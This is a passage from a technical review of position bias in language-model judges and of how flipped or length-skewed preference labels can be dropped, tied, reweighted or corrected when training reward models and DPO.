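Random variation between runs therefore can't explain these flips, but the judges' position preferences may still have been weak. Without random sampling, a judge that leans towards A by 51% to 49% gives the same verdict every time, and even a small effect from swapping the responses could reverse it. In the formulas above, p and q become 0 or 1, so the excess equals the flip rate even for very close pairs.

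A developer can find out how close the judge's decision on a pair is by sampling several verdicts in each order at a higher temperature. Reading the probabilities of the two possible verdicts takes less compute, but if the judge writes out its reasoning first, these probabilities reflect only that one piece of reasoning.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two commercial judges sometimes changed their verdicts on identical inputs, even with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. The paper also swapped the order of two models' responses and concluded that position bias had no effect for that pair, because the same model won all ten runs in either position. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that wins 80% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 60% when it comes second wins overall in both positions, despite a position bias of 20 points. The paper does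 caution that one model was clearly stronger and that closer answers might show an effect.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison 50 times for 29 questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The paper reports an average "flip rate" of 13.6%, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It doesn't measure how often verdicts change after an order swap, and it understates how often two runs disagree. If 80% of verdicts are for A, the flip rate is 20%, but two verdicts picked at random disagree 32% of the time. The paper's averages for easy and hard questions imply that two runs disagree roughly 14% to 21% of the time, as long as ties are rare.

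The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions. The average minority share was 23.6% on 15 questions and 2.9% on the other 14. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the overall average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With only 29 questions, these results are better evidence that repeats can disagree than of how often they disagree in a typical dataset.

The study also includes a useful control for judges that run without random sampling. Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning and compared the majority verdicts on ten questions. The verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. If rewording changes nearly as many labels as an order swap, the labels are fragile in general, and position may explain little of the effect of the swap.

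Repeating the same order and taking a majority vote makes position bias worse, even though the labels look more reliable because repeated votes agree. If the judge with p = 0.82 and q = 0.38 votes 11 times in each order, A wins the majority 99% of the time when A is first, and B wins it 80% of the time when B is first. The majority labels therefore flip about 79% of the time when the answers swap places, compared with 58% for single verdicts.

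### How often language-model judges flip

Researchers noticed that the order of the answers could affect the verdict soon after they began using language models as judges. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first response and ChatGPT the second. GPT-4's verdict was more likely to change after a swap when the two responses had similar scores.

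*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested the models that labelled its training data for summarisation. The largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position before and after a swap in 18% of pairs, and the two smaller versions did so in 21% and 56%. The largest model chose the first position in 94% of its flips, so its position bias was about 16 points, almost as large as its 18% flip rate.

Newer judges also differ in whether they favor the first or second answer. Zhang, Meng and colleagues ran three of them on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, at temperature zero and with ties allowed. The last column of the table converts their estimates of position bias into the chance that each judge would pick the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

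| Judge | First position twice | Second position twice | Chance of picking the first of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 24% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | 1% |

The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If these counts cover all of them, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second answer in both orders for 79% of pairs, so most of its labels in this experiment reflected little more than the display order. Zhang, Meng and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because their estimated range for its bias includes zero. However, its 106 flips split 68 to 38, which suggests a small lean. An unbiased judge would average 53 flips in each direction, with a standard error of about 5, so 68 is almost three standard errors too high. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several pairs come from the same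 news article.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, a set of consistency tests for judges. In a preliminary test on 1,120 answer pairs, they found inconsistent verdicts in

- 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct,
- 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and
- 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

These figures count every case in which the second verdict did not mirror the first, including ties in only one order and random variation, although the paper presents them all as position bias. We can't tell how much position contributed without the four outcomes or same-order repeats for these pairs.

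The paper also reports that the overall inconsistency rates of two Qwen3 models barely changed across ten runs of the full test, with variances of 2.2 and 6.7 millionths. A steady overall rate doesn't prove that the individual verdicts were stable, since a judge choosing at random would also have a steady rate. But with 9,750 pairs, random choices would give a variance of about 26 millionths. If each run covered all the pairs, the lower variances imply that mostly the same pairs were inconsistent each time. This suggests that order caused more of the inconsistency than random variation did, at least for these two models.

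The full test includes an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with answers only from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Every judge was less consistent on the hard set. The inconsistency rate rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat. A judge that seems reliable on pairs from different models may therefore be much less reliable on pairs from one model.

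A flip rate describes a judge on a particular set of pairs with a particular prompt. Four results for GPT-4o-mini illustrate how much it can vary:

| Pairs | What counts as inconsistent | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, easy set | Any verdict that isn't mirrored | 16% |
| SummEval summaries | Same position twice | 30% |
| SAGE, hard set | Any verdict that isn't mirrored | 50% |
| WP-Bench, long outputs | Same position twice | 79% |

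The SummEval rate is again based on an assumed 1,000 pairs, and the WP-Bench figure comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The prompts and scoring rules differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, a published flip rate can't replace a swap test on the pairs a developer plans to use.

### Do people flip too?

The evidence on human judges is weaker, partly because people may remember a pair they have already judged. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and language-model judgments across several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Both the people and the model gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. If the same people judged both copies, memory may have raised their consistency.

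Feng, Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving the two orders to different people. They recruited 20 graduate students and used a sample of 50 questions. The verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Two people can disagree about a pair in either order, so these figures mix differences in taste with any effect of position. They aren't directly comparable with the rates for language models, each of which was checked against itself.

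Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected human preferences without swapping the order of the responses. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. The second response therefore won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs with a preference, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

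The paper suggests two other explanations. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of tasks and behind in 33.9%. These ratings don't settle which explanation is right, because annotators could see both responses when they gave them. Showing a sample of the same pairs in the opposite order would distinguish the two.

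### When display order is tied to the source model

Position bias does the most damage when one model's responses always appear in the same position, because the bias then looks like a preference for or against that model in the labels.

Suppose model X writes slightly better answers than model Y, with d = 0.5 on a typical pair, and the judge has a bias of b = 1 towards the first position. The table gives the share of labels that favour X under different arrangements.

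| Arrangement | Labels favouring model X |
|---|---|
| Judge without position bias | 62% |
| X always first | 82% |
| X always second | 38% |
| Random order | 60% |

If X is always second, the labels rank the two models in the wrong order, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score Y's style higher. The names-only test from the previous section would be 82% accurate when X is first and 62% accurate when X is second, but it couldn't show that position was partly responsible.

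Randomising the order of the responses prevents the judge's position bias from consistently favouring either model, but it doesn't correct individual labels. The judge still picks the first response too often, and these errors add noise to the labels for both models.

Yagubyan reports a result that could be explained by the order of the answers or by which model wrote them. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured response A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, and GPT-4o every response B, so Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own family's answers. It is also unclear which answer came first, because the paper describes randomising the order across repeats but treats A as the response the judge read first. With only 29 questions, the true share favouring A could be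 anywhere from about half to almost nine tenths.

Stored preference pairs often put the chosen response first, and a developer who tests a judge on them in that order will measure its accuracy incorrectly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared language-model labels with human ones. The model agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the response they had chosen came first, and 69.3% of the time when it came second. The gap reflects a bias towards the second position, and the average of about 66% is a fairer estimate than either figure.

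If a dataset records the display order, a count shows how often each source model's answer came first. Within every pair of models, each should come first about half the time. If not, the most direct way to fix the measurement is to have the judge compare a sample of the answers in the order it hasn't seen.

Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for separating a judge's position bias from its preferences using existing comparisons. Each source model is a point in a graph, and each comparison is a link between two models. The total for a closed loop of links is found by going around it, adding 1 for each step from the response shown first to the one shown second and subtracting 1 for each step in the other direction. An analyst can estimate both the models' scores and the judge's position bias only if the links connect all the models and at least one loop has a nonzero total.

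A pair shown in both orders forms a loop with a total of 2, so a swap always meets the second part of the condition. If every comparison puts a strong model first and a weak model second, every loop adds up to zero and the analyst can't separate bias from quality. Three models compared as X before Y, X before Z and Y before Z give a total of 1. The analyst can estimate the bias from these comparisons without any swaps, but only by assuming that the score gap from X to Z equals the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z.

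### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always picks the longer response, always prefers bullet points, or always recognises and favours a particular model has a flip rate of zero, however often it is wrong.

Shaik and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference answers. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, so at least three in ten of these stable labels were wrong by that standard. When the verdict flipped, the original was right 47% to 51% of the time.

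If one response really is better, a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on flipped pairs averages exactly 50% over both orders, which explains the second range. A judge with a flip rate of f therefore has an average error of at least f/2 across the two orders. Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 50.4% of JudgeBench pairs, so its average accuracy could have been no more than 75%. A low flip rate sets no useful limit on accuracy, because a judge can be wrong in both orders.

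Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that consistency can serve as a proxy for accuracy. Across 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on labelled questions from RewardBench 2. This supports using consistency to choose between judges of very different ability, since weaker models tend to be both less accurate and less consistent. It doesn't show that a stable label is correct, and it is little help in detecting a bias that all 13 judges share.

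A judge can be consistent even when neither response is a good choice. In *PARIKSHA*, the language model judge gave the same verdict in over 90% of repeated comparisons. But when human annotators found invented content in both responses, the model picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires pairs whose better response is known independently of the judge. These can come from mathematics problems with checkable answers or from expert labels on a random sample of the dataset. They should include some pairs where the longer response is better and some where the shorter one is, because a judge that always picks the longer response would also score well if the longer response were usually right.

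## Deciding what to do with labels that flip

When a judge picks answer A in one order and answer B in the other, the developer has two conflicting labels for one pair. The developer can deal with them in five main ways.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | It is simple, and a constant position bias cancels out of the remaining labels | It loses data, mostly close calls |
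| Record a tie | It keeps the information that neither response clearly won | It needs a training method that accepts ties |
| Average the verdicts into a soft label | It needs only a small change to the usual loss | It pulls real preferences towards 50% |
| Ask a stronger judge or a person | It can recover a real preference | It spends the most on the hardest pairs |
| Estimate and subtract the position effect | It needs swaps on only some of the pairs | It relies on a model of the bias |

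The best choice depends on why the labels flip. If the judge's labels change nearly as often when the same order is repeated as when the answers are swapped, the answers are probably close in quality, and a tie is a good label. If swapping changes many more labels than repeating does, position bias may be hiding real preferences that a better judge or a correction could recover.

### What dropping does to the remaining labels

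Take the model from the previous section, in which the log-odds of picking A are d + b when A is first and d − b when A is second. Here d is the difference between the judge's scores for A and B, and b is its bias towards the first position. If p and q are the two probabilities of picking A and the verdicts are independent, the odds that a pair with two matching verdicts favours A are

pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) = e^(d+b) · e^(d−b) = e^(2d).

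The position term b cancels. It still affects how many pairs survive:

share kept = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = cosh(d) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b)),

where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x). With d = 0.5 and b = 1, about 42% of pairs survive and 73% of those favour A. An unbiased judge reading each pair once would favour A in only 62%.

Dropping flipped labels therefore removes the bias but exaggerates the preference, doubling the log-odds from d to 2d. This happens even when b is zero, since a judge is less likely to pick the weaker response twice than once. The table shows the effect for b = 1.

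| Score difference d | Unbiased judge favours A | Pairs kept | Kept pairs that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 98% |

A reward model fitted to enough of these labels would rank responses correctly but double the gaps between their scores. In DPO, doubling the log-odds has the same effect as halving β, so the trained model moves further from the reference model unless β is doubled to compensate.

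The filter keeps some random labels. In the first row, the judge gives matching verdicts on 39% of pairs whose responses it rates as equal.

### When the position effect does not cancel

If the position bias b depends only on the prompt, it still cancels within each pair, but the filter removes more pairs from tasks where the bias is strong. Suppose d is 1 everywhere and b is 0.2 on coding questions and 2 on essays. The filter then keeps 60% of the coding pairs and 29% of the essay pairs, so an even mix of the two becomes two-thirds coding.

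If b depends on which response comes first, it doesn't cancel. Let the bonus for coming first be b₁ for response A and b₂ for response B. The odds that a kept pair favours A become e^(2d + b₁ − b₂). A judge might give a larger bonus to longer answers, such as 1.5 for a long answer A and 0.5 for a short answer B. Then 73% of the kept pairs would favour A even if d were zero. Swapping the answers can't reveal this problem, because any two probabilities p and q fit the original model for some d and b.

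The verdicts may also not be independent. A judge that always gives its most probable verdict picks the same response in both orders when |d| > |b| and flips when |d| < |b|, so dropping flips removes every pair that is closer than the size of the judge's bias. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the judge flips every time and the filter keeps none of those pairs.

### How much data pipelines lose

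Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZooWork-ShopRanker*, use a strict version of this filter. They train models to rank products for online shoppers, using the same Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models. They keep a training pair only if judges from two model families pick the same product in both orders, which left a core set of about 4,400 pairs.

The paper doesn't report the share of training candidates that survived, but its benchmark allows an estimate. Three judges compared 23,000 pairs of neighboring products from an existing ranking. A judge counted as committed only if it picked the same product in both orders. The benchmark kept the 10,511 pairs (45.7%) on which at least one judge committed and no two committed judges disagreed. All three judges agreed on 8.0% of the 23,000 pairs, and one of the two training judges committed on only 8.5%, so the stricter training rule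 would have kept between 8.0% and 8.5%.

No judge committed on almost all the discarded pairs (12,350), and committed judges disagreed on only 139. This suggests that most of the discarded pairs were close calls, although a judge that flipped because of position bias also counted as uncommitted. The ranking models' results also support this reading, since every model was 20 to 26 points less accurate on pairs that only one judge had decided than on pairs that all three had decided.

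Keeping only the stable pairs therefore makes preferences look clearer than they are. Suppose half of 10,000 pairs have d = 0 and half have d = 2, with b = 1. Dropping the flips keeps about 1,970 of the equal pairs and 3,550 of the clear ones, so the share of equal pairs falls from 50% to 36%. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs has fewer examples of similar answers to learn from, and reinforcement learning will require it to tell such answers apart.

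Collecting more pairs may not make up for the loss. To find useful new training pairs, Xue and colleagues chose those that their current model scored almost equally. The share of these pairs with clean, agreed labels fell from 26% to 6% as training went on, because many of the new pairs contained two good products or two bad ones.

Removing data can still improve a model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of DPO datasets, removed pairs whose labels disagreed with an independent reward model, and the resulting Llama and Qwen models improved on almost all benchmarks. This is at best indirect support for dropping pairs whose labels flip, because that filter targets labels that look wrong rather than labels that change when the answers swap places.

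A developer can also drop part of a judgment instead of the whole pair. *CriterAlign* (2026) has a language model compare two programs on several criteria, and discards only the criteria on which the verdict changes when the programs swap places. Before filtering, 44.4% of the verdicts favoured program A and 31.5% favoured program B, a gap of 12.9 points. Afterwards B led by 0.9 points, whereas A led by 1.6 in human judgments. Similar totals don't prove that the individual labels are right. It is also unclear how much evidence was discarded, because the paper reports 34% of the verdicts but its totals before and after filtering imply 26%.

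### Recording a tie or a soft label

The rule of recording a tie when swapping the answers changes the verdict comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), according to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judges. The 2023 paper tested judges on pairs of similar answers from one model, and only GPT-4 was consistent on more than 60% of them. With any of the other judges, the rule would have made at least 40% of these pairs ties.

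The rule also has to cover pairs where an answer wins in one order and ties in the other. *JudgeBench* (2024) counts this as a win, and treats opposite verdicts or two ties as a failure to decide. A developer building training data could use the same scheme and record the undecided cases as ties.

Ties are common in preference data. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with wins, losses and ties, found identical quality scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and ties in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. But a flipped verdict doesn't always mean the responses are equally good, because a judge with a strong position bias will flip on many pairs in which one response is clearly better. Recording those pairs as ties teaches the model that the responses are equal.

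A soft label gives the same message through the ordinary loss. Let t be 1 if A won twice, 0 if B won twice and 0.5 if the label flipped, and let m be the model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss becomes

loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m).

The loss is smallest when σ(m) equals t. For a flipped pair, t is 0.5, so training pulls the two scores together. Including the pair twice with opposite labels, each at half weight, has the same effect.

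Averaging the two orders understates a real preference when the judge has a position bias, as the previous section showed, but Cai and colleagues prove that averaging never reverses the preference if the bias is constant. Judging the pair once, in random order, gives the same expected label but with more noise than averaging two verdicts.

Averaging over both orders is more informative when the judge rates the size of the difference between answers instead of just picking a winner. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares each candidate answer with a human-written reference in both orders, averages the judged differences and builds training pairs from the results. In a test on 300 situations, two judges agreed on which candidate was better 87.7% of the time with this method, and 74.6% when they scored each candidate separately. The two methods differed in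 scoring format as well as the number of orders, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

### How DPO handles a tie

DPO has no label for a tie, so every stored pair has one response marked as the winner. If that response wins with true probability γ, DPO would ideally reach a score difference of log(γ / (1 − γ)). For a tie, γ is 0.5 and the ideal difference is zero, so the trained model should keep the relative probabilities that the reference copy gives the two responses. But the loss on a single tied pair keeps pushing the marked winner's score up. These pushes cancel only across many similar ties labeled in opposite directions.

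Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of including such pairs. For two translation tasks, they sampled translations from a language model and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one labelled the winner. For a summarisation task, the tied pair for each prompt was the one whose two summaries a DPO-trained model scored most similarly.

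Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the best performance on all three tasks and kept the trained models closer to the reference model. The drop in performance fits the common practice of leaving out pairs that are close in quality. Chen and colleagues point out that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and that Qwen2's developers paired the best of several responses with the worst.

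They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(m − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α).

The Davidson model, from 1970, has a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = e^(m/2) / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν),

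P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν).

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that equal responses tie half the time. Training then minimises the negative log probability of the outcome recorded in the dataset.

The difference shows up in how each loss corrects a tied pair that the model currently scores one point apart (m = 1):

| Treatment of the tied pair | Correction to m |
|---|---|
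| Ordinary DPO, with A as the nominal winner | +0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Rao-Kupper tie | −0.37 |
| Davidson tie | −0.12 |

Ordinary DPO widens the gap, while the other three narrow it. With the new losses, Chen and colleagues could add tied pairs without the drop in performance. In the version published in 2025, they also report better results than DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

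The Davidson model fits swapped verdicts especially well. Under the earlier assumptions, the probabilities that A wins twice, B wins twice and the label flips are in the proportions

e^d : e^(−d) : 2cosh(b).

These are the Davidson proportions with m = 2d and ν = cosh(b). The Davidson loss is therefore the right one for a judge with a constant position bias, if the developer records every flip as a tie. The correct ν is 1 for an unbiased judge, which is the value Chen and colleagues chose, and 1.54 for a judge with b = 1. This match comes from algebra, not from an experiment. The ties in the experiments were pairs with nearly equal scores, so it is uncertain how well the method works on flips from a strongly biased judge.

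### Asking a stronger judge or a person

In the previous section's example of 1,000 pairs, 240 got the opposite verdict after the swap. Sending only those pairs to a second judge costs about a quarter as much as having it label all 1,000. The second judge should read each pair in both orders and be able to call a tie, because flipped pairs are harder to judge than average.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses escalation on tens of millions of pairs, but with a different trigger. If the current best reward model agrees with a recorded label, the pair stays as it is. If not, language-model judges make the final decision. This avoids judging every pair twice, but the reward model's faults affect which labels are reviewed. If it favours length, for example, pairs in which the longer answer was wrongly preferred would go unreviewed.

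Having people label the flipped pairs is the most expensive option, and they often disagree with each other on close pairs too. It may be better to have them label only a random sample of the flips. If they call most of the sample ties, the developer can record the rest as ties. If they usually agree on a winner, the judge is missing real differences and a better judge is worth paying for.

### Estimating and subtracting the position effect

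The flips themselves reveal the size of a constant position bias. When a label flips, the odds that the first position won both times are e^(2b), whatever the difference in quality. With F flips towards the first position and S towards the second, this gives

b = ½ · ln(F / S).

The same example had 180 flips towards the first position and 60 towards the second, so b is about 0.55. A developer can use b to correct pairs that the judge scored in only one order, provided that the judge gives a probability and not just a verdict. If b is 1 and the judge gives A a probability of 0.82 when A is first, the log-odds are 1.5. Subtracting b leaves 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. When both orders are available, averaging the log-odds for A from each removes b without the need to estimate it.

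Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, jointly estimates each judge's b and the judge's scores for the source models. It then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' shared ranking closer to people's preferences.

Cai and colleagues evaluated DIAL on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three datasets with human labels. They collected about 410,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges, showing each pair in both orders. In one test, they kept all the verdicts in one order but only 5% of the swapped ones from the five judges that flipped most often. A simpler method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while DIAL's predictions remained stable on all three datasets. DIAL's predictions also remained stable after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless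 of content.

DIAL also performed fairly well in a simulation where position bias varied from pair to pair. As the standard deviation of b rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between DIAL's scores and the true human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Using only the 800 simulated human comparisons gave a correlation of 0.89.

These results are about ranking models, which is easier than labelling individual pairs because errors average out over many comparisons. You can't tell from a source model's score which response is better on a particular prompt. For preference data, the more useful finding is that swapping a small share of pairs can be enough to estimate the bias. Swapping 5% of the pairs adds 5% to the number of judgments, while a filter that checks every label doubles it.

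### Does balancing the order improve agreement with people?

Removing position bias makes labels more consistent, but they may still not match human preferences. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured how removing this bias affects agreement with humans for judges that follow a rubric, in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. Such a judge reads one response and picks a score from a list of described options, and it may favour those at the top or bottom. The experiment reordered the scores rather than two competing responses, so it is only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

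The researchers tested six judges on two datasets with human ratings. Each judge scored every response ten times, and the researchers compared three ways of ordering the score options: balanced orders, in which each score appeared equally often in each position; random orders; and one fixed order repeated ten times. Scores from balanced orders correlated significantly better with human ratings than scores from the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.08, and never significantly worse.

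Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing improves agreement only when the judge is strongly biased. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the more biased judges, gained about 0.08 on both datasets. But Gemma-3-12B gained nothing on one dataset where its bias was strong, and GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, gained 0.02 on the other.

Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%, while ten repeats of the fixed order gave 8%. If the same holds for pairs, a developer with money for two readings would do better to use the second on the swapped order than on a repeat of the first.

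Among four responses to the same prompt, switching the scores from the fixed order to balanced orders changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. This happened even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had little overall position bias, so a judge with little overall bias can still produce many labels that depend on the order.

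## Changing the data when labels follow surface features

To keep labels from following length, formatting or source model as closely, a developer has to change which pairs the model trains on or how much each pair counts. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't fix this problem. The methods that take the least work drop or reweight existing pairs. Others add new pairs in which the surface feature doesn't predict the winner.

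### Dropping pairs with large length gaps

Zhang and colleagues found that length helps predict the labels in SHP, so they tried dropping every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other. This left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They then used DPO to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on both the filtered and the full data.

The filter cut the trained model's average response length from 108.8 words to 56.6. Preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, fell by only 0.11 points. Reward accuracy, which uses the DPO score and so compares each probability with the reference model's, stayed about the same. The data the filter removed, almost half of the total, had therefore nearly doubled the length of responses while adding little to accuracy.

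This tradeoff is good if the extra words were padding. The accuracy figures can't show whether they were, because they measure the model's performance on stored responses, not on the responses it writes.

The rule also removes pairs in which a much shorter response won, which are the best counterexamples to a length preference. It still leaves a smaller skew in the remaining pairs. In the earlier invented breakdown of 10,000 pairs by length gap, dropping the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps leaves 8,000 in which the longer response wins 57% of the time, a larger skew than WebGPT's.

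### Filtering by information per pair

Zhang and colleagues also filtered pairs by their pointwise information, which is negative when a model gives the recorded label a lower probability with the responses than without them. They measured it with the small model T5-base, dropped every pair with a negative value, and trained Mistral-7B on the rest.

| Dataset | Filter | Pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
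|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless | None | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-harmless | Negative values dropped | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| HH-harmless | Random pairs dropped | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback | Negative values dropped | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

On HH-harmless, training on the filtered data worked better than training on the full data or on a random subset of the same size. On UltraFeedback, the filter mainly saved training time, since one accuracy measure rose by half a point and the other fell by more than a point. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five separate slices of UltraFeedback, the slice with the lowest values was the least useful, and the middle slice and the one just above it were the most useful.

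This filter removes labels that are hard to predict, which can make a shortcut worse. Suppose that the longer response wins 62% of pairs and that the measuring model has learned only length. Each pair won by the longer response then has a value of 0.31 bits, and each pair won by the shorter one has −0.40 bits. Dropping the pairs with negative values would remove every pair won by the shorter response, and length would predict all the remaining labels.

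Weakening a shortcut requires filtering in the opposite direction. When a feature carries too much information, Zhang and colleagues recommend computing each pair's value from that feature alone and dropping the pairs with the highest values. They also warn that averaging the old values over the remaining pairs doesn't give the new dataset's information, because measuring that requires training a new model on the filtered data.

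### Dropping or reweighting the surplus

In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the longer response won 6,200 and the shorter won 3,800. Dropping 2,400 of the longer response's wins at random balances the data and leaves 7,600 pairs.

Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight, here 0.5/0.62 = 0.81 when the longer response won and 0.5/0.38 = 1.32 when the shorter one did. Both groups then count equally. Unequal weights make the results noisier, as if the dataset were smaller, and the usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

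(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / 10,611 ≈ 9,400.

If the longer response wins in a share p of N pairs, where p is at least one half, dropping pairs leaves 2(1 − p)N of them, and reweighting gives an effective sample size of 4p(1 − p)N. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 pairs.

| Longer response wins | Pairs left after dropping | Effective sample after reweighting |
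|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| 62% | 7,600 | 9,400 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

Reweighting wastes less data, but dropping examples reduces training compute and works with software that doesn't accept weights. Neither method can help if the shorter response never wins, because there are no counterexamples to keep or upweight.

Data that is balanced overall can still contain skews in opposite directions that cancel out. The next table shows the breakdown by length gap after applying the two weights, 0.81 and 1.32.

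| Length gap | Longer response wins, before | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 51% | 39% |
| 10% to 50% | 63% | 51% |
| Over 50% | 82% | 74% |
| All pairs | 62% | 50% |

A model trained on the reweighted data could still learn to prefer a much longer answer, and could now also learn to prefer a slightly shorter one. Computing separate weights for each band fixes this and reduces the effective sample to about 8,600.

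Balancing length also leaves most other skews in place. Suppose that in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs, exactly one response has a list. The longer response has the list in 4,000 of these pairs and wins 70% of the time. The shorter response has it in the other 2,000 and wins 54% of the time. The response with the list therefore wins 65% of the 6,000 pairs, and it still wins 61% after reweighting for length.

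A surface-only predictor can handle several features together. If it gives the recorded label a probability of p, the pair gets a weight of 1/(2p). With length as the only feature, this formula gives the same weights as before. The probabilities should come from a predictor that didn't train on the pair, and they have to be accurate, not just on the right side of 50%. Large weights also need a cap, because a label with a predicted probability of 2% would get a weight of 25, and some labels that unlikely are mistakes.

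### When balancing goes too far

Balancing can overcorrect. In the first section's example, a model trained on data with no average length gap learned to penalise length.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) reports a similar result on WebGPT. It compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on length-balanced data and one trained with the paper's own method, ALBM. ALBM gives each response separate scores for quality and length, then weights the length score according to the prompt. The last two columns show how often each reward model disagreed with the label, with test pairs split by the relative length of the two responses, apparently according to whether the chosen one was longer.

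| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when the longer response won | Errors when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing harms performance on questions for which people want a long answer. The table only partly supports this, because they label the pairs in the fourth column "length-sensitive" based on which response won, not on what the question required. Any method that weakens a reward model's preference for length will increase errors in that column and reduce them in the last. If the judges were biased towards length, some of the new errors in the fourth column are cases where the reward model is right and the judge's label is wrong.

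Their second experiment is better evidence. They used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those from a model trained with the ordinary reward model. With balancing, answers averaged 125 in length, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, while the ordinary reward model led to an average of 261. The balanced model's answers won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. They won 20% and lost 56% on the length-sensitive questions, and the result was close to even on the others. ALBM's answers averaged 228 in length, won 37% and lost 28%.

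GPT-4o may also be biased toward long answers, which would exaggerate the harm. But balancing did unintentionally push the answers well below their starting length.

ALBM changes the reward model, but a developer can apply the same idea to the preference pairs. After someone has marked which prompts call for detail, the developer balances answer length only in pairs from the other prompts. This keeps legitimate preferences for long explanations in the data.

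### Choosing weights by their effect on the model

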